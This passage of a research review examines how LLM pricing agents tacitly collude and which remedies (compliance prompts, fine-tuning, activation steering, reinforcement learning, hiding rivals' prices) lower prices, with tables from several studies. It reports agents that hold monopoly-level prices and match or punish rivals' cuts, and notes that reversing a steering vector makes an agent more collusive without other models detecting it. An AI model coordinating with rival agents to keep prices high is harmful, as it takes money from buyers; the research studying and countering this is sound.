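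The reminder about undercutting probably produces the effect. The agents of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were also told to explore many strategies and to settle on one only when confident that it was the most profitable. Their prompt had no such reminder, and half of their ungoverned runs ended in severe collusion. The games differ, so this comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the experiment in which Fish and colleagues inserted sentences in favor of undercutting into agents' plans and saw prices fall slightly.

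Changing the agent's goal works badly. When Riemer and colleagues told the small DeepSeek model to minimize the average market price, it charged 1.318, well under the competitive price. Each seller's profit fell by almost half, so no firm would choose this goal. When they told the model to maximize demand, it charged 1.839, more than when it was maximizing profit.

P1 and P2 also show that a legal review of a prompt's wording would achieve little. A lawyer would find nothing to remove from P1, even though it led to higher prices than P2, so a firm that wants to know whether its prompt is safe has to test it by running it.

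### What a firm gives up

Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms would voluntarily instruct their agents not to collude. If one of two sellers at the monopoly price moves to the competitive price, its rival's profit drops from 33.75 to 11.80, so the rival has a strong incentive to cut its price too. Even an instruction that works perfectly therefore raises the firm's profit only until the rival follows.

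An instruction that pushes prices too low reduces the seller's profit from the start. At a price of 1.044, the seller would win almost every buyer from a rival charging 1.925 but still earn only about 4 per period.

How much a firm loses also depends on the price its agent charged before the ban. GPT-5.4 was barely overcharging, and the ban cost each seller about 9 percent of its profit. A seller at the monopoly price would lose 34 percent. Firms are therefore least likely to adopt the ban voluntarily where buyers would gain most. Agents that charge more than the monopoly price, like the untreated GPT-5-mini pair at 2.31, are an exception because they earn little more than competitive sellers do. Moving them to the competitive price would cost each seller about 7 percent of its profit and give buyers about six times their current surplus. A self-interested owner would earn more, however,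 by lowering the price only to the monopoly level of 1.925.

Riemer and colleagues argue that competition between firms will not solve the problem, because firms want whatever raises their profit, suppliers of pricing agents will compete to provide it, and a firm that holds back may fall behind. When Fish and colleagues paired a P1 seller with a P2 seller, however, the P2 seller earned more, which counts against the claim that a firm that holds back may fall behind. A firm facing a P1 rival would gain by switching to P2, the more competitive prompt, even if it had no concern for the law. But GPT-4 sellers earned less when both used P2 than when both used P1. Switching to P2, like cutting prices, is profitable only if the rival does not follow, and firms that review their prompts every few months have plenty of time to notice that they earn more when both keep P1.

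### What authorities and lawyers tell firms

Official advice concerns responsibility and procedure and does not prescribe wording for a pricing prompt. Glad's warning in May 2026 that firms cannot blame the model matches the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it. The US Justice Department's guidance on antitrust compliance programs, revised in November 2024, covers whether a firm assesses the antitrust risk of AI and pricing software as it deploys them, what it does to reduce that risk, and whether its compliance staff take part.

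This is compliance by design, the idea that a firm should build the limits of competition law into its pricing system from the start. It requires more than a sentence in a prompt. A firm that adds a ban on collusion and never checks its effect could end up like the owner of the small DeepSeek model, which priced near the monopoly level despite a prompt that banned collusion. In a lawsuit, the ban might even hurt the firm, as evidence that it knew about the risk.

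Enforcers have taken the risk seriously for some time. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official, as reported by the law firm Steptoe in 2025, on the prospect of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". They also describe the department's settlement with RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. A prompt that forbids collusion would not remove such information from an algorithm's inputs.

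Private lawsuits may also become easier to bring. Riemer and colleagues point to a 2025 California law, Assembly Bill 325, which protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The wording of a prompt matters more when a case can proceed on indirect evidence. They tested one prompt with a warning that cutting prices when a competitor raises them could start a price war that would be bad for both. Many managers would consider this ordinary business advice, but to a court it would look like an invitation to keep prices up, even though the small DeepSeek model charged no more with that prompt than without it.

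In practice, a firm should remove any text that recommends restraint towards competitors, state what the agent should do instead, and test the complete agent with and without the instruction. It should keep the test results with the prompt, since they are better evidence of good faith than the instruction alone.

### Disclosing the prompt

Outsiders can see a firm's prices but not its prompt. Keppo and colleagues consider monitoring and verification impractical at present. A firm could show an agency one prompt and run another, or change the prompt after an inspection. If firms had to disclose their prompts, the agency would need a way to establish which prompt was in use on a given date.

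Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues record a cryptographic digest of the file that contains their simulated market's rules. The digest is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A firm could likewise register a digest of each version of its prompt and hand over the text only if an agency asked. The agency could then check that the text was the one the firm had registered. It would also need the agent's logs, because a match would not prove that the firm had run that prompt.

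Disclosure would expose the crudest cases, in which a firm explicitly orders its agent to collude. Riemer and colleagues found that such an order raised the small DeepSeek model's profit index from 0.442 to 0.611. An agency that discovered one would have evidence of the firm's intent, but not of an agreement with anyone. Firms that know an agency may read their prompts would presumably stop writing such orders.

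However, an agency that only read prompts would miss most of the problem, because most of the prompts in these experiments look harmless. Prices rose above the competitive level when firms asked only for profit, and sometimes when they forbade collusion. The agency would learn more by running the disclosed agent in a test market. This would require the exact model version, the settings, the data feed and the notes the agent keeps between periods. Fish and colleagues changed prices by rewriting such notes without changing the prompt. Garra also suggests that regulators may have to look at instructions, written reasoning and behavior together.

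Firms should disclose their prompts to the agency in confidence. Sellers normally have to infer one another's plans from prices. If a firm published a prompt telling its agent to match every price cut, its rivals would know in advance that undercutting it would be unprofitable.

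## Training and steering the model towards competitive pricing

A compliance instruction leaves the model to work out what competing means, and the firm can delete it at any time. Changing the model itself might solve both problems. A developer can fine-tune a model on worked examples, shift its internal activations while it runs, or train it by trial and error in a simulated market. Each method has brought average prices to within three cents of the competitive benchmark in at least one test. It is harder to tell whether the agents learned to compete or only learned a price that happened to be right. If they only learned the price, the remedy may not work in another market.

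### Fine-tuning on economic preferences

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues tried to replace GPT-4o's default behavior with explicit preferences. They first had it play a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one player cooperates or defects and the other sees that choice before making its own. When GPT-4o moved first, it cooperated 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for human subjects, and its choices barely changed when the payoffs did. Describing the desired preferences in the prompt did not make its choices consistent, so the researchers fine-tuned it instead.

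They trained two versions. The rational version maximizes its own expected payoff. The moral version maximizes

(1 − κ) × (its payoff against the opponent it expects) + κ × (its payoff if the opponent copied its strategy),

with κ = 0.5. The second term stands for Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act.

To make each training example, the researchers drew four payoffs between 0 and 100 and calculated the best strategy, assuming that the opponent cooperates as often as the human subjects had expected other players to. The subjects had expected cooperation 33 percent of the time from a player moving first, 28 percent from one responding to cooperation and 11 percent from one responding to defection. The researchers then wrote up the example as a conversation containing the goal, the game, the worked calculation and the answer.

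In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. Suppose a rational player moving first expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.28 if it cooperates and 0.11 if it defects. It cooperates, because its expected payoff is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting. Moving second, it always defects, because 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. With the same payoffs, the moral formula favors returning cooperation, because two players who do that get 81 each, whereas a player who exploits its own copy gets 90 in one role and 34 in the other, an average of 62.

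For each version, OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusted GPT-4o's weights to make it reproduce the worked answers in 400 such examples. In four-fifths of the examples, a player with other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would have chosen differently.

None of the examples involves prices, so the pricing game tests whether the preferences carry over to pricing. Lu and colleagues used two prompts, P1, which they call collusive, and P2, which they call competitive. They report three runs of 300 rounds for each pairing and prompt, although one caption gives two runs for the mixed pair. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

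| Sellers | Price under P1 | Price index | Price under P2 | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two untrained GPT-4o | 1.838 | 0.81 | 1.528 | 0.12 |
| Two rational | 1.726 | 0.56 | 1.475 | 0.00 |
| Two moral | 1.639 | 0.37 | 1.436 | −0.08 |
| Mixed pair: the rational seller | 1.656 | 0.40 | 1.483 | 0.02 |
| Mixed pair: the moral seller | 1.683 | 0.46 | 1.490 | 0.04 |

Both trained versions charged less than GPT-4o under both prompts, but three runs are too few to show how much of the difference is due to chance. The rational pair's prices under P2 averaged 1.475 but varied widely, with some above the benchmark and some below it.

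The moral agents' low prices are hard to explain by their preferences. A seller with κ = 0.5 gives half its weight to what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and that amount is highest at the monopoly price. Two sellers with these preferences would each set a mark-up of μ/(1 − (1 + κ)s) instead of the competitive μ/(1 − s), and would charge 1.71. The moral agents charged less than this under both prompts. Lu and colleagues describe a price below the benchmark as consistent with Kantian preferences, but their formula includes only the seller's own payoff, not the buyers', and implies a price above the benchmark.

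Training must therefore have lowered prices in some other way. The worked examples may have made GPT-4o calculate more carefully or made it less accommodating. Either way, a developer could not use the formula to predict how a different κ would affect prices. The rational version also learned to cooperate every time it moved first, even when its own stated beliefs made defecting the better choice. The researchers suspect that cooperation was the right opening move in too many of their training examples.

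This kind of training may add little to newer models. Without any fine-tuning, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini already played these games almost exactly as a self-interested player would.

### Steering the model while it runs

Each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer can shift the model's behavior without changing its weights or prompt. Riemer and colleagues built a steering vector for the small DeepSeek model from records of its own pricing.

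The researchers first looked for the periods that most changed where a market was heading. They ran ten two-seller markets for 300 periods each with the plain instruction to maximize profit. They then went back to each period and simulated the next ten periods ten times, which took about 300,000 simulated periods in all. The average profit index across these replays shows where the market was heading. They kept the 50 periods with the largest rises in this average (towards collusion) and the 50 with the largest falls (towards competition), leaving out the first two periods of each run because these always had an outsized effect. Their appendix describes the selection differently, as the 50 periods with the highest expected profit and the 50 with the lowest. That method would partly pick out markets where prices were already high, whatever the agent had just decided.

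For each chosen period, they fed the prompt and the agent's written reasoning back through the model and averaged the activations over the reasoning. This gave 3,584 numbers per layer. The steering vector v is the average for the 50 collusive periods minus the average for the 50 competitive ones, scaled to a length of 1. When the agent later sets prices, the software replaces the activations h at the chosen layer with

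h + m × v

for every word or part of a word that the agent writes. A negative m pushes the agent towards competition and a positive m towards collusion. Of the four layers for which the researchers report pricing results, layer 18 of 28 gave the closest link between m and the price. Near the end of the network, at layer 26, there was no link at all.

| Steering strength m | Average price | Profit index |
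|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.494 | 0.013 |
| −35 | 1.506 | 0.045 |
| −15 | 1.529 | 0.162 |
| 0 | 1.669 | 0.442 |
| +15 | 1.675 | 0.400 |
| +35 | 1.738 | 0.625 |
| +50 | 1.766 | 0.781 |

At full strength, steering left the price two cents above the competitive benchmark. None of the instructions Riemer and colleagues gave this model brought the price as close. Prices also varied much less between runs, and the margin of error fell from 0.070 to 0.013. Even the mildest competitive setting, −15, produced about four-fifths of the fall in price.

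The result has the same weakness as GPT-5.4's response to a ban on collusion. Every run began within five cents of the competitive price, so the agent may have just stayed there. It would help to know what the steered agent charges when it has no rival. If it still charges about 1.49, steering has taught it to price low rather than to compete. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that adding a vector to every activation can damage a model's general competence if the vector's strength is badly chosen.

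They also tested steering in other settings, but they report most of these results as correlations between m and the price across the seven strengths. A correlation near 1 means the price moves reliably with m, but it does not measure how far the price moves. With three sellers, all steered, the correlation was 0.92. Three unsteered sellers charged an average price of only 1.551, so there was less overpricing to remove.

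Steering only some of the sellers worked less well. Steering one of two sellers gave a correlation of 0.87, and steering two of three gave 0.85. Steering one of three gave only 0.54, which could be due to chance. This matters in practice because a voluntary remedy would start with one firm.

When the researchers raised the unit cost from 1 to 3.20 and changed the other prices to match, the correlation with two steered sellers was 0.89. At a unit cost of 10 it was 0.46, which again could be chance. The profit index still followed m closely, though.

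A steering vector works only on the model it was built from, so the researchers built new vectors for five Qwen3 models from the same set of periods. At m = −50, prices averaged 1.480 for the model with 4 billion parameters, 1.508 for 8 billion, 1.569 for 14 billion and 1.486 for 32 billion. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion, averaged 1.575 and varied widely. These prices are encouraging, but the comparison omits the Qwen3 models' unsteered prices, so it does not show how much steering contributed.

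### Reinforcement learning and the choice of opponent

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, and training makes the more rewarding ones more likely. This method needs no worked examples, but the model does need an opponent. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents and got some agents that priced competitively, some that accommodated their rivals and some that punished them.

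In each round of training, the model played groups of eight sessions, each lasting 16 periods. The software scored each price by adding the profit from that period to the profits from later periods, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period. It then made the model more likely to choose prices that had scored above the group's average for that period. In a second version, only the current period's profit counted.

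After training, Tran and Yu paired each agent with a copy of itself. To find out how an agent reacts to undercutting, they duplicated a running market, forced one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10 percent for one period, and compared the other seller's prices in the two markets. A response of 1 means the other seller matched the whole cut. The table gives results for the first training run of each kind.

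| Training opponent | Profit that counts | Price index | Response to a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Current and later | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| | Current only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | Current and later | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| | Current only | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A rival that often undercuts | Current and later | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| | Current only | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and earned about an eighth of the competitive profit. Training against copies of itself brought its price down to the competitive level within 50 rounds. But it had learned only to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the competitive mark-up of 0.47, whatever its rival did. Its copies never undercut it systematically, so training did not link a good price to the rival's price.

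A rival that copies the agent's last price gives the agent a reason to keep its price high, because a price cut wins customers for only one period before the rival matches it. When later profits counted, the agent learned to hold the monopoly price against this rival. When only current profit counted, it undercut the rival until the price was competitive. Two copies of the agent that counted later profits both charged 2.00, twice their cost. They had learned to avoid price cuts that a rival would match, but not to match a rival's cuts, so either could have raised its profit from 33.3 to 42.1 for a period by dropping to 1.80. The GPT-4 agents in the experiments of Fish and colleagues look similar, since they wrote about avoiding price wars with rivals that barely retaliated.

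The rival that often undercuts charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cuts it by 10 to 25 percent about half the time. Against this rival, the agent learned to match its opponent's last price. Two copies of this agent also charged 2.00, but now each fully matched a 10 percent cut, and the cut lost money. They were colluding tacitly, although their training had rewarded them only for coping with an unreliable rival. The result was not dependable across the nine training runs. Seven produced pairs with high prices, but a 10 percent cut lost money in only four of those seven. In the remaining two runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

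A harsh price war would have been better for the agent than matching, because it would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten periods. The agents tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies per run, so they never learned to use it. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one reply out of ten, the agents in all four runs learned to start them. An older trial-and-error algorithm that tries every price learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though it needed thirty times as much experience. Training that explores more widely could therefore produce agents that punish more severely.

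In these experiments, the safest choice for a developer who wants competitive prices was to reward only current profit, which led to the competitive level against all three opponents. The high prices appeared when the agent was rewarded for future profit as well and its rivals reacted to price changes. A firm that trains its own agent is likely to include both conditions, because they make the simulation more realistic.

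The results may not hold for larger models. When Tran and Yu trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 against the copying rival, it kept its price high during training, but the prices set by two copies of it then drifted well below the competitive level, to a price index of −1.38.

### Training for low regret

Regret offers another way to reward competitive pricing. It is the extra profit that a seller could have earned with a different pricing rule, given the prices its rivals actually charged. In the simplest version, the alternative is one fixed price. If π(p, r) is the profit from charging p when the rival charges r, regret over T periods is

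the highest value of Σ π(p, rₜ) for any fixed price p, minus Σ π(pₜ, rₜ).

If two sellers both hold the monopoly price, each could earn 7.42 more per period by undercutting the other, so after 300 periods each has a regret of 2,226. At the competitive price, regret is zero. The calculation takes the rival's prices as given, so it leaves out the threat of retaliation that deters a colluding seller from undercutting. A model trained to keep its regret low should therefore keep undercutting until the price is competitive.

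*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) proposed training a model to minimize its regret directly. The software generates random sequences of payoffs, lets the model choose, calculates its regret and adjusts the weights to reduce it, so nobody has to supply examples of good play.

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) extended the method to swap regret, a stricter measure. Swap regret is what a seller would have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price, for instance by charging 1.60 whenever it charged 1.90. If average swap regret shrinks to zero for every seller, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller would gain from such a replacement.

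In the pricing game, only the competitive price meets that condition. A seller never does best by charging more than about 1.80, however high the rival's price. If neither seller goes above 1.80, neither has reason to go above 1.61, and repeating this step leads down to the competitive price of 1.473. The same reasoning, starting from low prices, rules out anything below 1.473. Ordinary regret gives a weaker guarantee because it rules out only gains from switching to a single fixed price.

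No one appears to have tested a language model trained this way in a pricing market yet. Park and Ozdaglar prove their result for a single-layer network. They show that training could settle on weights that implement a known low-regret algorithm, but not that it will. Their network also takes as input the payoff that every option would have given in each period. A simulator can calculate that, but a real seller sees its sales only at the price it charged and would have to estimate the rest.

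Experiments on full language models have used simpler tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Google's Gemma2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models chose repeatedly among 5, 10 or 20 options with unknown average rewards. Training lowered both models' regret, which is the reward they missed by not always choosing the best option. The task resembles a seller searching for a good price without a rival, so the results do not show what happens when another seller adapts.

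Without further training, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model reasoned correctly about how to solve the task 87 percent of the time, but in 58 percent of those cases it still chose the option that had looked best so far. This result favors training agents on their actions over training them on their written reasoning.

Tran and Yu rewarded pricing agents only for current profit. Their study is the closest evidence from pricing because that reward also leaves out retaliation. The agents reached the competitive price, but they did so with a fixed mark-up, not by responding to their rivals.

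### Who would do the training

Data and computing requirements are not the main obstacle to training. Lu and colleagues needed 400 computer-generated examples and a commercial fine-tuning service. Tran and Yu needed three to four hours on one graphics processor for each self-play run in the pricing game, though larger models would take longer. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so the developer and firms that run an open model themselves can use it, but a firm that uses a closed model over the internet cannot. Riemer and colleagues see steering as having an advantage for regulators, because an outside party could build and check a steering vector from a small set of examples without access to the developer's training process.

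The same tools can raise prices. Changing the sign of m turned the most competitive agent in the steering experiment into the most collusive one, and other models that read its reasoning could not tell the difference. In reinforcement learning, changing the opponent raised the price index from about 0 to 1.17. A firm that controls the training therefore has the same reason to avoid the remedy as a firm that controls the prompt, and it can hide its choice more easily.

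A developer that supplies many sellers is better placed to train for competitive pricing. It could offer a separate pricing model that customers cannot alter. Training the general model instead would change how it behaves in other tasks, such as negotiating for a customer. Riemer and colleagues warn that methods that change the weights give less assurance that the effect is limited to pricing. Lu and colleagues ran the only check of side effects. They found no clear harm on four benchmarks for safety, bias and factual accuracy, and their fine-tuned models resisted attempts to bypass safety rules better than GPT-4o did.

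### Whether the effect lasts

None of these experiments retrained a competitively trained agent to seek profit, but doing so would probably not be difficult. If 400 examples can lower GPT-4o's prices by 5 to 20 cents, a similar number could plausibly raise them again. Riemer and colleagues expect changes to the weights to last longer than steering, which stops working once it is switched off. They would also withdraw an agent's certificate after any further fine-tuning or added prompt.

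Changing the prompt can undo much of the benefit of training. Switching from the competitive prompt (P2) to the collusive one (P1) raised the price by 0.310 for untrained GPT-4o, 0.252 for the rational version and 0.203 for the moral version, so training removed at most about a third of the prompt's effect. Untrained GPT-4o charged less with the competitive prompt (1.528) than the moral version did with the collusive one, so a firm that is willing to change only the prompt or the training would do better to change the prompt.

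Tran and Yu showed that one line of prompt text can override the prices an agent learned in training. They added "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B agents, most of which had been charging about 2.00. Sixteen of them opened at exactly 1.34 in nearly every session, and twelve then kept to it for at least nine periods in ten. All 19 had trained against the copying or the undercutting rival, so the test shows only that a low reference price can displace high learned prices. Nobody has tried a high reference price on a competitively trained agent, but the untrained model also copied the number, which suggests that the tendency to copy comes from the model and not from the training.

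New markets are even harder for agents that have learned a fixed mark-up. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, the agent trained against copies of itself still added 0.50 to its cost. It therefore charged 10.50 when the competitive price was 14.73, and its profit fell to 11 percent of the competitive level. This overcorrection was not visible in the original market. The larger Qwen3-1.7B adapted better, with a mark-up of about 4 when the competitive mark-up was 4.73.

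Steering has not clearly passed this test. Riemer and colleagues list competitive prices of 3.69 and 10.49 for their markets with unit costs of 3.20 and 10. A plain change of currency would give 4.71 and 14.73. By their figures, the competitive mark-up is about half a dollar in all three markets, so an agent that always added half a dollar to its cost would have looked competitive in all of them. Anyone who buys a trained or steered agent should test it at several cost levels where the competitive mark-ups should differ.

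### Whether a trained seller loses out

A seller trained to price competitively, like one that follows a compliance instruction, gains only until its rival also cuts its price. An agent that ignores its rival, like the one trained against copies of itself, at least will not follow a rival back to high prices.

Lu and colleagues provide the only pricing results for two differently trained sellers in the same market. Under P1, the moral seller settled on a price and rarely moved, and the rational seller charged slightly less and earned more. If sellers steadily charged the average prices in these runs, each would earn roughly the following per period:

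| Seller's version | Profit against a rational rival | Profit against a moral rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| Moral | 28.5 | 28.6 |

The rational version earns more than the moral one against either rival, so a firm free to choose between them would not pick the moral one. Two untrained GPT-4o sellers would earn about 33.2 each, more than any trained pair. These figures are rough because each price comes from three runs, but on them a firm has no reason to pay for the training, so a developer or an authority would have to require it.

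## Limiting what the agent sees of rivals' prices

A seller that cannot detect a rival's price cut cannot punish it. Firms, platforms and agencies can therefore try to weaken tacit collusion by changing the data a pricing agent reads, without changing the model or its prompt. In experiments with language models, hiding rivals' prices removed between a quarter and two-thirds of the overcharge, but prices stayed above the competitive level. Hiding prices is also hard in practice because sellers have to show them to buyers.

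### Why detection matters

The basic condition for tacit collusion assumes that a rival always notices a price cut. Suppose instead that it notices with probability ρ. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price still gains 7.42 in that period. If the rival notices, both sellers charge the competitive price from then on, and each loses 11.46 per period. If it doesn't, both carry on at the monopoly price. Cheating is then worth

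D + δ[ρN + (1 − ρ)C]/(1 − δ),

where C, D and N are again a seller's profits from holding the monopoly price, undercutting it and competing. Holding the price forever is worth C/(1 − δ), which is at least as much when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)) = 7.42/(7.42 + 11.46ρ).

Keppo and colleagues prove the same formula for a simpler market, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and a cheating seller can cut only to the competitive price. In the logit market that cut gains only 3.04, so less patient sellers can sustain collusion:

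| Chance that the rival notices a cut (ρ) | δ needed if a cheating seller picks its best price | δ needed if it must cut to the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Limiting what agents see of rivals' prices is unlikely to stop collusion among sellers that calculate whether cheating is worthwhile. A firm that reprices daily and discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a δ of about 0.9997, so ρ would have to fall below 0.02 percent to make cheating worthwhile.

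The ρ in a seller's condition is the probability that its rival notices if it cheats. If seller 2 can no longer see prices, seller 1 can cheat with less risk of being noticed, but seller 2's own risk is unchanged. Collusion requires both sellers to hold the price, so for equally patient sellers the theory predicts that hiding prices from one undermines collusion as much as hiding them from both.

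Keppo and colleagues also assume that sellers never mistakenly suspect a rival of cutting its price. In practice, such mistakes can also end collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) describes a market with two Q-learning algorithms, which learn to set prices by trial and error. Only one of them could see swings in demand. When it lowered its price in a boom, the other reacted as if its rival had cheated. The resulting price wars led to low prices in both booms and slumps.

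### Hiding prices from one seller

Keppo and colleagues tested the prediction with two patient DeepSeek agents. Both saw their own past prices, sales and profits, but only one also saw its rival's past prices. Over ten runs the average price was 1.576, compared with 1.801 when both agents saw their rival's prices. The overcharge fell from 22 percent of the competitive price to 7 percent, and the price index fell from 0.73 to 0.23.

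In the run described in detail, the blinded agent chose 1.60 early and stayed there, explaining that it preferred a cautious approach without data on its rival's current price. The sighted agent tried 1.65, got no response, and began testing 1.55 in period 41. It noted that its rival stayed at 1.60 regardless, and settled on 1.55. This fits the theory, since the agent undercut a rival that could not see the cut. At those prices, the sighted agent would earn about 27.7 per period and the blinded one about 24.8, whereas each would earn 32.7 if both charged 1.80.

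However, the size of the fall may depend largely on the price the blinded agent happened to choose early on. It kept its early choice of 1.60, and the other agent charged close to 1.53, the best reply to that price. If the blinded agent had started at 1.90 and stayed there, the best reply would have been about 1.65, and both prices would have remained high. The average price barely varied across the ten runs (a standard deviation of 0.007), so this model probably chooses a similar starting price each time, but another model may choose a different one.

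Over five runs with GPT-5-mini, the overcharge fell only from 57 to 42 percent. The average price of 2.087 was still above the monopoly price of 1.925. If both sellers charged that average, buyers' surplus would double from 11 to 22, compared with 71.5 under competition, and each seller's profit would rise from about 24 to 32. For agents that charge more than the monopoly price, hiding data from one seller therefore mainly corrects overpricing that also hurts the sellers.

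### Hiding prices from every seller

Bichler and colleagues hid each seller's prices from the other. They ran Gemini 3 Flash agents with the P1 prompt in the same logit market, five times for each setup, and measured prices at the end of each run. They also replaced the period-by-period record with a summary that listed each price the agent had charged, the average sales and profit at that price, and how these were changing. When the agents could see each other's prices, the summary also included the rival's average price.

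| What both agents saw | Average price | Price index | Buyer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, including the rival's prices | 1.91 | 0.97 | 33.7 |
| Full record of own results only | 1.73 | 0.56 | 49.6 |
| Summary, including the rival's average price | 1.71 | 0.53 | 50.7 |
| Summary of own results only | 1.61 | 0.31 | 59.2 |
| The same, with the agent setting price probabilities | 1.59 | 0.24 | 61.1 |
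| The same, with a decision only every 50 periods | 1.53 | 0.14 | 66.1 |

The last two setups limited the agents to 21 prices, which shifts the benchmarks slightly, so small differences in the index mean little.

Hiding rivals' prices removed about two-fifths of the overcharge on average, but the result was unreliable. The index ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 across runs, and the highest was within the range of the untreated runs. Summarizing the record lowered prices by a similar amount and did so in every run. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

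The lower prices seem to reflect real competition and not just confusion, because they left the sellers with less to gain from further price cuts. When both agents saw everything, the two sellers could together have gained at least 13.7 per period by each switching to its best reply. With rivals' prices hidden, that figure was 7.0, and it was below 3 in all the setups that combined hiding with a summary.

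Hiding data also changed what the agents wrote about. With the full record, they discussed the rival's behavior or how to deal with it in 98 percent of their notes, and mentioned price wars in 26 percent. When the rival's prices were hidden, they discussed the rival in only 45 percent. In two versions that combined hiding with a summary, they did so in 6 percent or less and never mentioned price wars. This may explain why the remedy works even on agents that should, in theory, be patient enough to collude with very little information, because an agent that isn't thinking about its rival doesn't fear a price war. But it can't be the whole explanation, since summaries alone lowered prices just as much while the agents still discussed the rival in 82 percent of their notes.

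Hiding rivals' prices from one DeepSeek agent produced a lower price index (0.23) than hiding them from both Gemini agents (0.56), but the models, prompts and starting points differ too much to conclude that restricting one agent works better than restricting both. Testing both versions on the same model would show whether the remedy works by hiding price cuts or by giving sellers unequal information.

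### What an agent can learn from its own sales

An agent that cannot see a rival's prices can still see their effects on its own sales. The most profitable undercut lowers the other seller's sales from 36.5 units to 21.7. Demand did not vary randomly in the experiments above, so an agent could in principle have noticed every cut.

Random demand would make it harder for a seller to detect a rival's price cut from its own sales. If each of 100 possible buyers chose independently, a seller's sales at the monopoly price would typically vary by about 5 units from one period to the next. A drop to 21.7 would still stand out, but if the rival cut its price only to 1.85, the seller's average sales would fall to 32.4, a drop that could easily be due to chance. That small cut would still earn the rival an extra 3.4 per period, almost half the gain from the best cut. Hiding prices should therefore work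 best in markets with few buyers or erratic demand, where sellers can make small cuts unnoticed.

It should work worst where products are identical, because a seller that is undercut even slightly then loses all its customers. Bichler and colleagues tested such a market, where each unit cost 0.10 and buyers would pay up to 0.36. They paired a fully informed agent with one that received only a summary of its own results. The informed agent often charged high prices. The blinded agent kept selling as it raised its price, so it followed its rival upwards. The lowest price on offer averaged 0.26 near the end, compared with 0.356 when both agents saw rivals' prices, and the blinded agent took 71 percent of the profit. These are single runs, but they show that an agent can find a high price without seeing anyone else charge it.

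Older algorithms can also reach collusive prices without seeing rivals' prices. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), markets of three and five deep reinforcement-learning agents produced similar prices whether or not the agents saw their rivals' prices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) examines bandit algorithms, which learn only from the results of their own choices. When two identical bandit algorithms choose without randomness, they always end up at collusive prices. They make the same moves at the same time, so neither finds out what it would earn by undercutting the other. A broad class of bandit algorithms that keep choosing partly at random never ends up at collusive prices in the long run. An agency that hides rivals' prices from bandit algorithms would therefore gain nothing unless it also made sure that they kept choosing partly at random.

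### Delayed, averaged and public data

A platform or data supplier could delay showing sellers their rivals' prices. If the delay is k periods and sellers learn of cuts in no other way, a cheating seller earns D for k periods instead of one, and collusion holds when δᵏ is at least 0.39. For daily prices, a week's delay raises the required δ to 0.88, and a month's delay raises it to 0.97. Both are well below the δ of a normal firm, and a sharp drop in sales would reveal a large cut much sooner. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms give sellers delayed or aggregated data, but they tested only summaries. Delayed data may still help with language models by drawing the agents' attention away from their rivals, as hiding prices did.

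There is more evidence for showing the agent average prices. The summary that included the rival's average price roughly halved the price index, though it also condensed the agent's own results, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) varied how often two Q-learning sellers changed their prices at the same moment. Sellers that saw their rival's current price colluded however their updates were timed, while those that saw only its average price since their own last update colluded only when the updates were closely synchronized. This makes sense because, if both sellers always reprice together, the rival charges only one price between updates and the average equals that price. Averages should therefore cover several of the rival's price changes.

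Shortening the history an agent sees appears useless, because the agent needs only a rival's latest price to match it or punish the rival for it. When Bichler and colleagues gave agents only the last five periods, including rivals' prices, the price index was 1.13.

Erasing an agent's memory has the same weakness when the price is on public record. In another market in *Sticky Collusion*, the researchers erased the memory and chat history of five sellers. The sellers then read the record of past trades and kept to the old price for all ten remaining hours. This test is weak because no seller in that market could gain by undercutting and most sessions were already trading near the competitive price.

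A rule that banned only private data would leave most of the problem in place, because the agents in Fish and colleagues' study overpriced when the only information they had about a rival was its posted prices.

A firm that wants to hide rivals' prices from its agent must block every source of them. Fish and colleagues note that newer models can search the web, so an agent might still find the prices online after the firm removes a data feed. Notes from earlier periods may also contain rivals' prices. An outside auditor would need a log of everything the agent read, which Bichler and colleagues recommend that firms keep.

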